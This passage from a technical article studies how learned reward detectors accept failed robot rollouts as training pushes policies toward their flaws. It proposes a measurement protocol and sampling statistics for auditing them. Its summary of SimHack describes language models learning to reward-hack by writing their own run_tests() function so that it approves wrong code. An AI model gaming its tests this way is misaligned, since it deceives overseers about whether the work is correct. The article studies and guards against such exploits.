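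The controller's design probably explains much of the rest. It caps the chance of releasing the cube at 98%, and every trained run reached that cap. In the other 2% of attempts at the tray, the robot keeps hold of the cube at a height drawn from the same settings as its successful releases, which tend to be low. The 1.8% of hovers that remained after training may therefore be mostly a product of the cap. Guan and colleagues say that if removing the cap or separating the two sets of heights made the effect disappear, the explanation should be narrowed accordingly. A neural network policy might not link holding and releasing in this way, and their one pilot run with such a policy produced hardly any hovers.

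The paper also lists other limits. The result comes from one VLM, one task and one camera in simulation. The researchers designed the experiment after seeing earlier data and reused some of the same random seeds, so it doesn't count as an independent confirmation. Each trained run left only 4 to 15 hovers to judge. The experiment shows that coverage shift can happen, but doesn't estimate how common it is.

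### Why one prediction worked and the other didn't

Luo and colleagues measured the reward model on rollouts from the policy they were about to train, whereas the error map came from scenes that people had designed. A batch of rollouts from the initial policy would have revealed what the map missed. In a follow-up with the same VLM, task and camera, Guan and colleagues' initial policy hovered in 322 of 2,000 attempts, and the VLM classified 96 of those (30%) as successes.

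The two groups also asked different questions. The four-step check predicts only whether a failure will become more common, and it would probably have been right about hovers. The initial policy succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and the VLM had accepted every success in the staged scenes, so its overall acceptance rate must have been well above its 30% acceptance rate for hovers. The check would therefore have predicted a decline in hovers, and they fell from 16% of attempts to 4.7% when the controller trained on the VLM's verdicts. But the check does not predict changes in the false-positive rate, which rose from 30% to 48% on hovers during that training.

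The follow-up also allows a rare direct measurement of exploitability, because it included a matched group trained on ground truth. Accepted hovers fell from 4.8% of attempts to 2.3% after training on the VLM's verdicts, and to 0.9% after training on ground truth. Counting hovers alone, the VLM's exploitability in this setting was about 1.4 percentage points. The false-positive rate on hovers would not have shown this difference, because it was about the same in both groups.

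A failure category can also be too broad to have a stable error rate. With the same VLM and task but the oblique camera, Guan and colleagues tracked hovers and cases where the cube was left on the edge of the tray. In the staged scenes, the VLM accepted these failures 45% as often as it accepted successes. In the first round of training it accepted them 82% as often, and four rounds later 97% as often. The categories stayed the same, but the failures in them looked more and more like successes.

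This breaks the assumption behind the simple filtering formula, which multiplies each outcome's share by the same acceptance rate in every round. With rates from the staged scenes, the formula predicted that 0.3% of final attempts would end in one of these failures, but 16.0% did. Across all eight settings, the formula's average error on the tracked failures was 5.1 percentage points with staged rates and 3.9 with rates from the policy's first round, compared with 7.8 when assuming no change. The researchers did this analysis afterwards, but it suggests that measuring acceptance rates on the policy's own rollouts only partly solves the problem.

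### Failures that the first batch doesn't contain

Wrong-object failures made up at least 14% of the initial rollouts in every study where the check worked. If a behaviour never appears in the batch, it has no score to compare, and reweighting the batch cannot predict that it will spread.

The statistical name for this reweighting is importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution, each with a weight, to estimate averages under another. The standard measure of how much information survives the weighting is the effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, explain it as the number of draws from the second distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. Its exact value is usually impossible to calculate, so researchers approximate it as

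effective sample size ≈ (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

This equals the number of rollouts if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single rollout has all the weight.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains an exploit that scores 1, while every other attempt scores 0.5. At β = 0.1, the reweighting formula gives the exploit e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other attempt, so the optimal policy would use it in 13% of attempts. If a laboratory checks 512 initial rollouts, there is a 60% chance that none of them contains the exploit. Then all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 512, its maximum, and the predicted share of exploits is zero. If the exploit appears once, the effective sample size drops to 19 and the predicted share is 23%.

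A low effective sample size is therefore a useful warning, but a high one may only mean that the dangerous behaviour is missing from the sample. Elvira and colleagues make the same point with an example in which the two distributions are identical. The effective sample size then equals the number of draws, however rare the event, while the relative error of the event's estimated frequency grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

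The method also gets worse the further training moves the policy. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions an accurate estimate needs about exp(KL) draws, where KL is the divergence between the two distributions. Picking the best of 1,000 samples gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, which requires about 370 draws. Luo and colleagues' Robometer policies ended about 2.46 nats per decision from the first drawer policy. Over the 75 decisions in each attempt, that totals about 185 nats, which would require around 10⁸⁰ rollouts.

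Much of this divergence is probably in small movement details that don't affect which drawer opens. That would explain why 512 rollouts were enough to predict the direction of change, although they would be too few to reconstruct how the trained policy behaves.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies behaviour that is too rare to sample directly. For each query in a test set, it estimates the probability that a language model will respond in some unwanted way. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so 1,000 queries can give a forecast for a deployment with 100,000. The forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test queries, and they don't cover a model that is still learning from a flawed reward, because they assume the model stays the same.

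A laboratory could also draw samples from a model that cheats more often, then weight them to estimate how often the original model would cheat. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tests whether this method, called importance sampling, can measure hacking when it is extremely rare, and whether changes in the estimate show that a model is on track to learn a hack. The rate is difficult to estimate because a huge number of texts can produce a hack, and a sample that covers only some of them is likely to make hacking look rarer than it is.

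Even an accurate measure of how often a model hacks before training may not be enough to predict when hacking will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems with known loopholes. In one version, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but it can write that function itself so that it approves wrong code. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers contained a hack. One model hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach onset. The time to onset for the same initial model also varied widely with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Onset came earlier with more answers per problem, probably because a rare hack was more likely to appear and be rewarded.

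Deng and colleagues therefore learned the dynamics from training runs. Their simulator tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each problem, and estimates how a reward for an answer to one problem changes the answers to others. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its error in predicting the median onset of hacking was 11.3%, and its ranking of the set-ups correlated with the true ranking at 0.85. Predicting further runs from five real runs of each set-up was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

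The simulator was also used to select four problem orders predicted to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. But the simulator requires earlier runs in which the hack appeared and a program that can recognize the hack. A robotics laboratory would first have to train several policies against its detector and label their failures, and the laboratory still couldn't anticipate an exploit that none of those policies had found.

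## How can false positives be measured while the policy learns?

To measure false positives during training, a laboratory can save copies of the policy at intervals, collect new rollouts from each copy, and compare the detector's outputs with ground truth. Training a second group of policies on ground truth shows how much of any change in false positives comes from training on the detector. Much of this is established practice. Luo and colleagues used simulator labels that were withheld from the reward model, a matched control, and repeated tests on fixed seeds, and Guan and colleagues worked out which rates to report. Neither group has tested the combined protocol proposed here, which reports a separate false-positive rate for each kind of failure at each checkpoint.

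### The protocol

1. Choose a source of ground truth and keep it out of the reward.
2. Define success and each class of failure in advance, including near-successes.
3. Freeze the detector, along with its prompt, camera and threshold.
4. Train several policies against it and save checkpoints at set levels of optimization pressure.
5. Train a matched control group on ground truth.
6. At each checkpoint, run the policy on held-out seeds, then score and label every rollout.
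7. Plot the results against optimization pressure.

If the ground truth also feeds into the reward, the policy can learn to exploit flaws in both the ground truth and the detector, and both may then label failed rollouts as successes. The control group always carries this risk because its reward is the ground truth. It is therefore sensible to have a person watch some of the control group's successes, in case the policy has found a defect in the simulator's success rule.

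Defining the failure classes early stops a laboratory from fitting them to the mistakes the detector turns out to make. Guan and colleagues use an ordered list of rules and give each failure the first label that fits. A failure counts as a hover if the cube is still in the gripper and its underside is more than 6 mm above the surface it should rest on. Later rules cover cubes behind the goal or on its edge, and the last rule covers all remaining failures.

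Near-successes need their own class because they are hard for detectors to classify and an improving policy may produce many of them. For the drawer, one such class could be rollouts that open the middle drawer by 30 to 54 mm. Behaviour that nobody anticipated will fall into the catch-all class, so someone should check which failures in that class the detector accepts at each checkpoint. If these reveal a new kind of failure, the laboratory can define it and then test it on new rollouts, much as Guan and colleagues did after noticing the hovers below the tray's rim.

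The detector has to stay the same, or a change in its error rate could come from the detector instead of the policy. Luo and colleagues kept Robometer at one version and rescored 32 stored rollouts on a second software installation, which reproduced every score exactly. A laboratory that uses a commercial model through an API could rescore a few stored rollouts at every checkpoint to check whether the provider has changed the model.

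Luo and colleagues tested the policy at checkpoints after 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 training iterations and also measured its KL divergence from the initial policy. Iterations are easy to count, but the same number of iterations can change two policies by very different amounts. KL divergence is a better scale for runs that use one training method, but it isn't a fair way to compare different methods, as Gao and colleagues found with best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

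The control must start from the same policy as the group trained on the detector's reward, and use the same algorithm, number of attempts and form of reward. If the detector gives partial credit and the control gets only a yes or no, the control may learn more slowly for that reason alone. The frozen detector also scores the control's rollouts, but those scores are not used to train the control. If the false-positive rate rises as much in the control as in the detector-trained group, coverage shift is enough to explain the rise.

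Egashira and colleagues did not use separate test rollouts. At every training step, they calculated the true reward, the verifier's reward and both error rates from the 256 answers the model had just produced for training. This works because each arithmetic problem appeared only once. A robot usually trains on a few scenes repeatedly, and training adds random variation to its actions, so rollouts from training can differ from those of the finished policy. New rollouts on held-out seeds (numbers that fix random details, such as where objects start) avoid both problems. Luo and colleagues ran 41 policies on the same 512 seeds in the second drawer layout, for a total of 20,992 rollouts.

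Measuring the false-positive rate requires labels for rejected rollouts as well as accepted ones, because the rate depends on how many failures the detector rejected. Labelling only accepted rollouts takes less work and is enough to calculate accepted failures per attempt.

### What to report

Guan and colleagues recommend reporting task success, the failure rate, accepted failures per attempt and the false-positive rate for specified kinds of failure, together with the counts. If b is a failure class's share of all attempts and c is the detector's false-positive rate on that class, then

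accepted failures per attempt = sum of b × c over all classes

overall false-positive rate = accepted failures per attempt / sum of b.

For a detector that returns a graded score, Luo and colleagues count failed rollouts that score at least 0.5 as false positives. Reporting the average scores of successful and failed rollouts is also useful, because the policy trains on the score itself rather than on a yes-or-no verdict.

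The last quantity is the gap between the detector's average verdict and the true success rate. For a yes-or-no detector, this is accepted failures minus rejected successes, so a small gap can mean that the detector makes few mistakes or that its two kinds of mistake cancel out.

In the following invented example, the detector always accepts 90% of successes, 60% of wrong-object failures, 50% of near-successes and 5% of other failures. All figures are percentages, and all but the false-positive rate are shares of attempts.

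| | Start | Detector reward, halfway | Detector reward, end | Control, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 50 | 76 | 85 |
| Wrong-object failures | 4 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Near-successes | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Other failures | 66 | 32 | 8 | 6 |
| Overall false-positive rate | 13.4 | 22.8 | 39.2 | 34.0 |
| Accepted failures | 10.7 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Accepted wrong-object failures | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
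| Acceptance minus success | +8.7 | +6.4 | +1.8 | −3.4 |

From start to end, accepted failures fall from 10.7% to 9.4% of attempts while the false-positive rate almost triples, so reporting only one of them would be misleading. The false-positive rate also rises to 34% in the control, so most of the increase comes from coverage shift. Exploitability is 9.4 − 5.1 = 4.3 percentage points, and wrong-object failures account for 4.2 of those points.

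By the end of training, the detector rejects successes in 7.6% of attempts, and these nearly cancel the failures it accepts. This cancellation helps shrink the gap between the detector's success rate and the true one from 8.7 points to 1.8, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the detector became more accurate. Accepted failures are higher at the halfway checkpoint than at either end, so checking only the start and end would miss the rise.

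Sometimes comparing the detector's reward with actual task success is enough to reveal false positives. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut, using a VLM's output as the reward. The reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task. In one example, the VLM reported success when the arm had only picked up the nut.

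### Cheaper substitutes for full training

Full training runs are expensive, and a laboratory choosing between several detectors may want a quicker test first. Best-of-n selection needs no training at all. The laboratory collects one pool of rollouts from the initial policy, scores and labels them, and calculates what it would get by keeping the highest-scoring of n. Suppose the pool has N rollouts with different scores, and i is a rollout's rank counted from the lowest. If n rollouts are drawn at random, the chance that this one is drawn and scores highest is

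C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The other n − 1 rollouts must all come from the i − 1 that scored lower. Adding up these chances for the successes gives the expected success rate, and doing the same for each failure class gives a curve for every n from one labelled pool. The estimate gets worse as n approaches N, because it then depends on a few top-scoring rollouts.

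All the rollouts in a pool should start from the same scene. A policy can't choose where the objects are, so picking the best rollout from different scenes partly selects for easy scenes. With several scenes, the laboratory can calculate a curve for each and average them. Best-of-n still can't select behaviour that isn't in the pool, and with a yes-or-no detector, increasing n soon stops adding selection pressure.

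Repeated filtering and refitting is closer to real training, because each round collects new rollouts from the changed policy. Guan and colleagues used 700 attempts per run (six rounds of 100 and a final test of 100), compared with 5,040 training attempts in each of Luo and colleagues' full runs. They needed so few partly because they used a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, which can't discover the new movements that a neural network might. The method best suits a laboratory that plans to use the detector as a data filter. It requires an extra control that refits to all rollouts, since refitting alone can raise the false-positive rate.

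Luo and colleagues' selector, which chooses among 24 fixed noise sequences for a diffusion policy, is another compromise. After measuring each sequence's average reward and outcomes, a laboratory can use the reweighting formula to calculate the best selector at any pressure without training one. Across 26 comparisons (each a drawer run, or a stacking run tested with one decoy colour), the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The predictions used each run's actual reward gain, so they weren't made entirely in advance.

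A selector can also mislead about what full training will do. With Robometer as the reward on the drawer task, success fell in both selector runs that used GRPO, whereas full fine-tuning of the same underlying policy raised it. Wrong-object failures increased in both cases. The selector can concentrate on a few high-scoring sequences very quickly but can't improve the movements they produce.

### Rollouts in a learned world model

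A world model is a video generator that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each action. A policy can practise in it, which saves a lot of time on the physical robot, and a VLM can judge the generated videos. However, the generated outcome may differ from what would have happened in reality.

WorldGym, a method from Quevedo and colleagues, shows how large this error can be. They tested policies both in an ordinary simulator, which gave the true success rates, and in a world model with GPT-4o as the judge. For the policy that had produced some of the world model's training data, the estimates were too low on all four sets of tasks, for example 0.56 instead of 0.72. They then added random noise to the policy's actions, and the estimates became too high:

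| Noise added to actions | True success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The estimates rank the three noisy policies correctly, but their standard errors (about 0.15) are nearly as large as the differences between them. Like noise, optimization moves a policy away from the world model's training data, so the estimates could also become too high as training goes on. Objects in the generated videos sometimes vanished or turned into different ones, which would make the videos a poor test for wrong-object failures.

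Training the world model on real rollouts from the policy can reduce these errors. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded robot actions in a world model and compared the generated outcomes with the real ones. The test used 50 clips of the robot handling objects, 30 of them successful. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations alone, the world model generated a success for 11 of the 20 failed clips. When the training data also included the policy's own rollouts, with failures among them, it did so for 1 of the 20, but it generated a failure for 4 of the 30 successful clips, up from 2.

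They then used the world model to improve the policy. In each of two rounds, they collected 50 real rollouts per type of task, generated 500 imagined ones, and kept the imagined rollouts that a fine-tuned VLM judged successful with a probability above a chosen threshold. Success on the real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points over the initial policy, and 11.6 of those points came from the imagined data. The method is therefore useful for training, but the gain in success rate doesn't measure how many of the imagined rollouts were false positives.

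Measuring a detector this way requires separating its errors from the world model's. If a generated video shows the middle drawer opening when the real one would have stayed shut, a detector that reports success is right about the video. A laboratory could replay real action sequences, as Guo and colleagues did, and have a person label both the real and generated videos. Any difference between the two labels is a world model error, while a detector error is a mismatch between the detector's output and the label of the video it was given. This check needs repeating at later checkpoints, because a world model that is accurate for the initial policy may be inaccurate for a trained one.

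### Stopping or changing the threshold

If accepted failures rise well above the control's, the simplest response is to stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. The laboratory should choose the checkpoint on one set of seeds and report its results on another, because the best of several noisy measurements is probably partly luck. Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't fix the reward. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint they tested, and concluded that gentler optimization only slows the increase.

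Using a stricter threshold is a simple change whose effect is hard to predict. Guan and colleagues tried one in each of their eight filtering settings. They also tried a second check that required the VLM to accept the result from another camera as well. The table gives final success rates, averaged over five runs. Filtering with ground truth gave 97.0%.

| VLM | Task and camera | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Second camera |
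|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, oblique | 85.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, oblique | 87.0% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, oblique | 84.6% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, low front | 75.6% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, oblique | 96.4% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, low front | 95.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, low front | 95.6% | 94.6% | 97.4% |
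| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, low front | 91.4% | 72.8% | 93.8% |

The stricter threshold in the last row, 0.995, accepted only about a third of the successes in the staged scenes, and the final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. Fewer false positives help little if the filter also discards most of the successes the policy should learn from. Rejecting any attempt in which the VLM reported that the gripper still held the cube led to a similarly low success rate in this setting (71.0%).

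A threshold also can't separate failures that score as high as successes. Of the 256 highest-scoring rollouts among the 20,992 from the second drawer layout, 156 were wrong-object failures and 100 were successes, so no threshold would have fixed that filter. Adding the second camera never lowered success by more than 0.4 points, probably because it provides new evidence, but it requires more hardware and an extra query for each attempt the first view accepts.

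### Rewriting the instruction

Another option is to change the detector's prompt. Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, does this before training, using 3 to 10 successful demonstrations. It cuts each demonstration off at every time step, which gives many short clips that end before the task is done and some that end after. A second VLM sees examples of the detector's mistakes and rewrites the instruction, and the method keeps the new version if it scores better on

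share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

Because the weight is small, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. A prompt that accepts every success and 1% of failures scores 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.00, the same as a prompt that rejects everything. The search can therefore get stuck on a detector that never gives a reward, so the researchers repeat it from different starting points and keep the best result.

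For a simulated task of moving a can, the rewritten instruction lowered the false-positive rate on the demonstration clips from 26.1% to 0%, but it also lowered the share of successes accepted from 100% to 68.8%. Some of the new instructions were factually wrong but still worked, such as one that called a blue stick red because the VLM tended to classify it as red.

Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better in simulation. They were also tested on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, their success rate was 20% higher than that of policies trained with the original instruction, and it matched that of policies trained on ground truth. The real-robot test covered one task, with three runs per reward.

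The 0% false-positive rate was measured only on unfinished versions of successful demonstrations. None of those clips shows the robot opening the wrong drawer or dropping the can beside its target, so the rate could be much higher on a trained policy's failures. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction could overfit to so few demonstrations if the visual conditions change. Demo2Reward needs only a few demonstrations to improve a detector before training, but the improved detector needs the same measurements as any other.

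### Retraining on the policy's own failures

Training the detector on failures from the current policy addresses the cause more directly. VICE and the method of Singh and colleagues did this years ago for task-specific classifiers. Luo and colleagues tried a version with Robometer. They trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer rollouts, 288 of them from earlier policies in the project, including some trained on learned rewards. The reward was the classifier's output multiplied by Robometer's score.

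Five runs with the combined reward raised the average success rate from 23.0% to 38.5%, compared with 31.4% for Robometer alone. The share of rollouts that opened the upper drawer rose by 2.1 points (± 3.3) with the combined reward and 6.6 points (± 3.4) with Robometer alone. No single run measured wrong-object failures precisely enough to rule out an increase. The classifier was not trained on any rollouts from these runs or their tests, which matters because a detector will look better on failures it has trained on.

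For language models, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and that fully retraining it in every round takes too much computing power. Their method updates only a small part of the reward model and lets it use the policy's internal states. It needs no new labels, because it treats the answer the reward model scores highest as better and the one it scores lowest as worse. This improved the policy's results on dialogue and summarization, but it seems a poor remedy for false positives, because if the top-scoring answer is an exploit, the update would make the reward model prefer it even more.

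### Mixing in ground truth

A laboratory can also use ground truth for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect one every 10 steps kept the model improving in cases where the flawed verifier alone had made learning stall. In cases where the flawed verifier alone had made performance collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, but using the perfect one every 2 steps prevented it.

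At 256 answers per step, a 500-step run needs 12,800 true labels for the first schedule and 64,000 for the second. Both numbers are larger than the total of 5,040 attempts in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs. Checking one in ten of those robot attempts would take 504 labels, but no one has shown that this is enough for a robot.

With alternation, the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1 in most cases. The model learned to get the sums right but kept including the trigger in its answers, so the verifier accepted the few that were still wrong. The remedy would look like a complete failure from the false-positive rate alone, even though true performance had recovered. A robot might similarly compromise by opening both drawers, which counts as a success under Luo and colleagues' definition. Separately counting the rollouts that open the upper drawer would reveal this.

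Each of these changes alters the reward, so the earlier curve no longer describes what will happen in training. The laboratory has to repeat the measurements with the new reward and with seeds it didn't use to choose the change.

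## How many rollouts must be checked, and who decides what really happened?

Every measurement in the protocol depends on labels. At one minute per video, a person would need 84 hours to label the 5,040 attempts in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs, and two to nine hours to label the 120 to 512 rollouts used in their check before training. Laboratories will normally label only a sample, and what they can conclude depends on how many failures the sample contains and how often the labels are wrong.

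### Labelling the rejected rollouts too

Only the rollouts that the detector accepts go into the training set. Checking just those rollouts measures the detector's precision, but not its false-positive rate.

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot transferring a cube and inserting a peg, and kept, for each task, 500 episodes that the robot's own check had flagged as successes. According to the simulator, 47.6% of the flagged cube episodes and 31.8% of the flagged peg episodes had failed, so the check's precision was 52.4% on the cube task and 68.2% on the peg task. Its false-positive rate can't be calculated from these data because they leave out the episodes it didn't flag.

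A laboratory can recover the false-positive rate by also labelling a random sample of the rejected rollouts. Suppose a detector accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts, and the laboratory labels all 400 plus 100 of the 600 rejected ones. The numbers are invented:

| Verdict | Rollouts | Labelled | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 400 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
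| Rejected | 600 | 100 | 90 | 6 | 540 |

Each rollout's weight is one divided by its probability of being sampled. Each rejected rollout had a one-in-six chance, so each one that was labelled counts as six. The estimated false-positive rate is 60/(60 + 540), or 10%. Without the weights it would be 60/150, or 40%.

Labelling the other 500 rejected rollouts would hardly improve this estimate. The 95% interval is about 2.5 points either way, and nearly all of that width comes from having only 60 accepted failures, so the laboratory needs more rollouts to narrow it.

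### When the sample contains no errors

A detector that makes no mistakes in a sample can still have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate (the "rule of three"). If a detector makes no errors in 300 checked cases, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%.

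For example, all 18 of Robometer's success verdicts in the bowl experiment were correct. The exact formula, which is better than the approximation for so few cases, gives an upper limit of 15% for the share of wrong verdicts.

The cases also have to be independent. Guan and colleagues found that a VLM accepted none of 160 staged hovers above the tray's rim. If the hovers were independent, the upper limit on its false-acceptance rate would be 2.3% with 97.5% confidence. But they came from only 40 scenes, and hovers in one scene look alike, so Guan and colleagues counted scenes instead, which raised the limit to 8.8%.

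To measure a false-positive rate, the 300 cases must all be failures. A policy that fails half the time produces 300 failures in about 600 rollouts, while one that fails 3% of the time needs about 10,000.

### Failures become scarce

Measuring a detector during training takes more rollouts as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to test the detector on. In Guan and colleagues' coverage-shift experiment, the untrained policy hovered in 15.9% of attempts, so about 630 rollouts would contain 100 hovers on average. After training on true successes, the policy hovered in only 1.75% of attempts, so 100 hovers would take about 5,700 rollouts on average. To be 95% sure of getting at least 100, a laboratory would need about 6,700.

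A training run could have as few as four hovers left, in which case its measured false-positive rate could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The 20 runs together were still enough to detect an increase.

Physical robots make this harder. Luo and colleagues' hardware comparison used 120 trials per reward, which gave intervals of about ±10 points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing the intervals to ±5 points would take about 480 trials per reward. More training runs would also help, because the 120 trials came from only three policies.

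### A threshold checked on 40 rollouts

The VLM that Guo and colleagues used to filter imagined rollouts was too optimistic when it gave a plain yes or no, so they accepted a rollout only if it gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 rollouts that they had labelled by hand:

| | Plain answer | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 (44%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
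| 95% interval | 22% to 69% | 1% to 35% |
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Precision | 65% | 83% |

The intervals here are exact binomial intervals. The stricter rule probably helps. Both rules judged the same 18 failures, and if the threshold only turned acceptances into rejections, it corrected six mistakes and added none. If the rules were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time (two-sided sign test). But 18 failures are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 30%, which would have very different effects on a training set. Measuring a rate of 11% to within 3 points would take about 420 failures.

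The stricter rule also rejected more than half of the successes. It may still have been worthwhile for Guo and colleagues, since their world model could easily generate more rollouts.

### Choosing which rollouts to label

A laboratory can learn more from the same number of labels by using stratified sampling, which means dividing rollouts into groups by detector score and sampling each group at a different rate. This works best when the laboratory labels more rollouts from groups with mixed outcomes, because labelling 50 rollouts that all failed reveals little more than labelling the first ten.

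Take the 600 rejected rollouts from the earlier example. Suppose 450 score below 0.1 and 98% of them failed, while the other 150 score between 0.1 and 0.5 and 66% of them failed. For a fixed number of labels, the most precise estimate comes from making each group's share proportional to

group size × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate)).

This gives 63 for the low group and 71 for the high one, so 100 labels should be split about 47 to 53. A simple random sample would take about 75 from the low group and 25 from the high one. The 47/53 split makes 100 labels as informative as 180 random ones. The laboratory doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but it can estimate them roughly from a small pilot sample or an earlier checkpoint. It then weights each group separately, as before.

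The checked sample should include rollouts from every group, even those where the detector is confident. Labeling only the rollouts that score near the threshold would have missed the wrong-drawer rollouts at the top of Robometer's ranking in Luo and colleagues' second layout.

A laboratory can also choose which trials to run. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests methods for choosing camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions with a limit of 100 real-robot trials.

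### Correcting cheap verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), the predictions are outcomes in a simulator and the labels are outcomes on a real robot. The same method works when the prediction is a detector's verdict f (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and the label is the true outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure):

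estimated success rate = average of f over all rollouts + average of (Y − f) over the labelled rollouts.

The second term corrects the detector's bias. Suppose the detector accepts 60% of 10,000 rollouts, and a person labels 200 of them chosen at random. The detector wrongly accepted 16 of these and wrongly rejected 6, so the average of Y − f is (6 − 16)/200, or −5%, and the estimated success rate is 55%. The interval is about 4.6 points either way. With the 200 labels alone, it would be 6.9 points, and narrowing it to 4.6 would take about 440 labels.

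The method helps only if Y − f varies less than Y does. At a success rate of 55%, the variance of Y is about 0.25, and the variance of Y − f for this detector is about 0.11. But if the policy succeeded 97% of the time and the detector was still wrong in 11% of rollouts, the variance of Y would be only 0.03, and the 200 labels would give a better estimate on their own. The detector therefore has to become more accurate as the policy improves for its verdicts to keep improving the estimate.

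Badithela and colleagues tested a diffusion policy and a larger general-purpose robot model, and needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials to get similar bounds on performance. They also show a case where the simulator differs too much from reality to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

These methods estimate a success rate. The share of accepted failures still has to come from labelled rollouts that the detector accepted.

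### Why an audit set wears out

An audit set is a labelled sample that a laboratory sets aside to test its detector. Using it to choose a threshold or a prompt makes the chosen version look better than it is, just as choosing the best checkpoint does.

Suppose 20 prompts all have a true false-positive rate of 10%, and a laboratory tests each on the same 100 failures. If the prompts make unrelated mistakes, the best one will appear to have a rate of about 5%. Real prompts tend to share many mistakes, which shrinks this underestimate but doesn't remove it. Testing the chosen prompt on a fresh sample of failures would give an unbiased estimate of its true rate.

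The same thing can happen to a whole field. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) list "creeping overfitting" among four problems with well-known robot benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, CALVIN, every policy they tested did worse when they randomized the blocks' positions, even though the positions stayed within the training range.

A used audit set is still useful for development, and its failures can help train the next detector. The new audit set should contain rollouts from the current policy, since the old set contains failures that the policy may no longer produce.

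### Simulator state

So far we have treated the labels as correct. Labeling from simulator state takes the least work of the possible methods, because a program can label every rollout. But the audit by Song and colleagues found 21 defects that rejected attempts that had satisfied the instruction, in addition to the defects that let incomplete attempts pass.

When the rule wrongly rejects a completed task and the detector accepts it, the laboratory records a false positive, which makes the detector look worse than it is. For a policy called VPP, tested on the RoboDojo benchmark, repairing the rules turned 13% of the recorded failures into successes. A perfect detector would therefore have had a false-positive rate of 13% against the original rules.

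Rules that accept incomplete attempts can hide a detector's mistakes and spoil the control group. One task asked the robot to click a bell, but the rule accepted a gripper that stopped above the bell without touching it. After the rule was fixed, one policy's success rate on this task fell from 95% to 20%, while another policy kept all its successes. A control group rewarded by the original rule could easily learn to stop above the bell.

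Song and colleagues' repairs suggest what to check in any simulator. They measured whether the fingers were pressing on the object instead of trusting the command sent to the gripper, and they counted a success only after it had lasted one second. To find defects their review might have missed, they also had annotators check 50 randomly chosen candidates that it had rejected. The annotators found no real defects, so by the rule of three at most about 6% of the rejected candidates were real defects.

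Stored data can also contain errors. *Faster and Better?* (2026) lists 22 bugs in simulated robot benchmarks. In one benchmark, RoboCasa, a restored scene could be scored against the targets of a newly sampled scene, which reversed a saved success label. The same seed could also produce different scenes depending on what had run before, which would undermine any comparison of two policies on shared seeds.

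### People and instruments

A person can judge any task, including one that nobody has written a rule for. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes human verdicts as the labels closest to the intended task, but warns that they are expensive and can be subjective or inconsistent.

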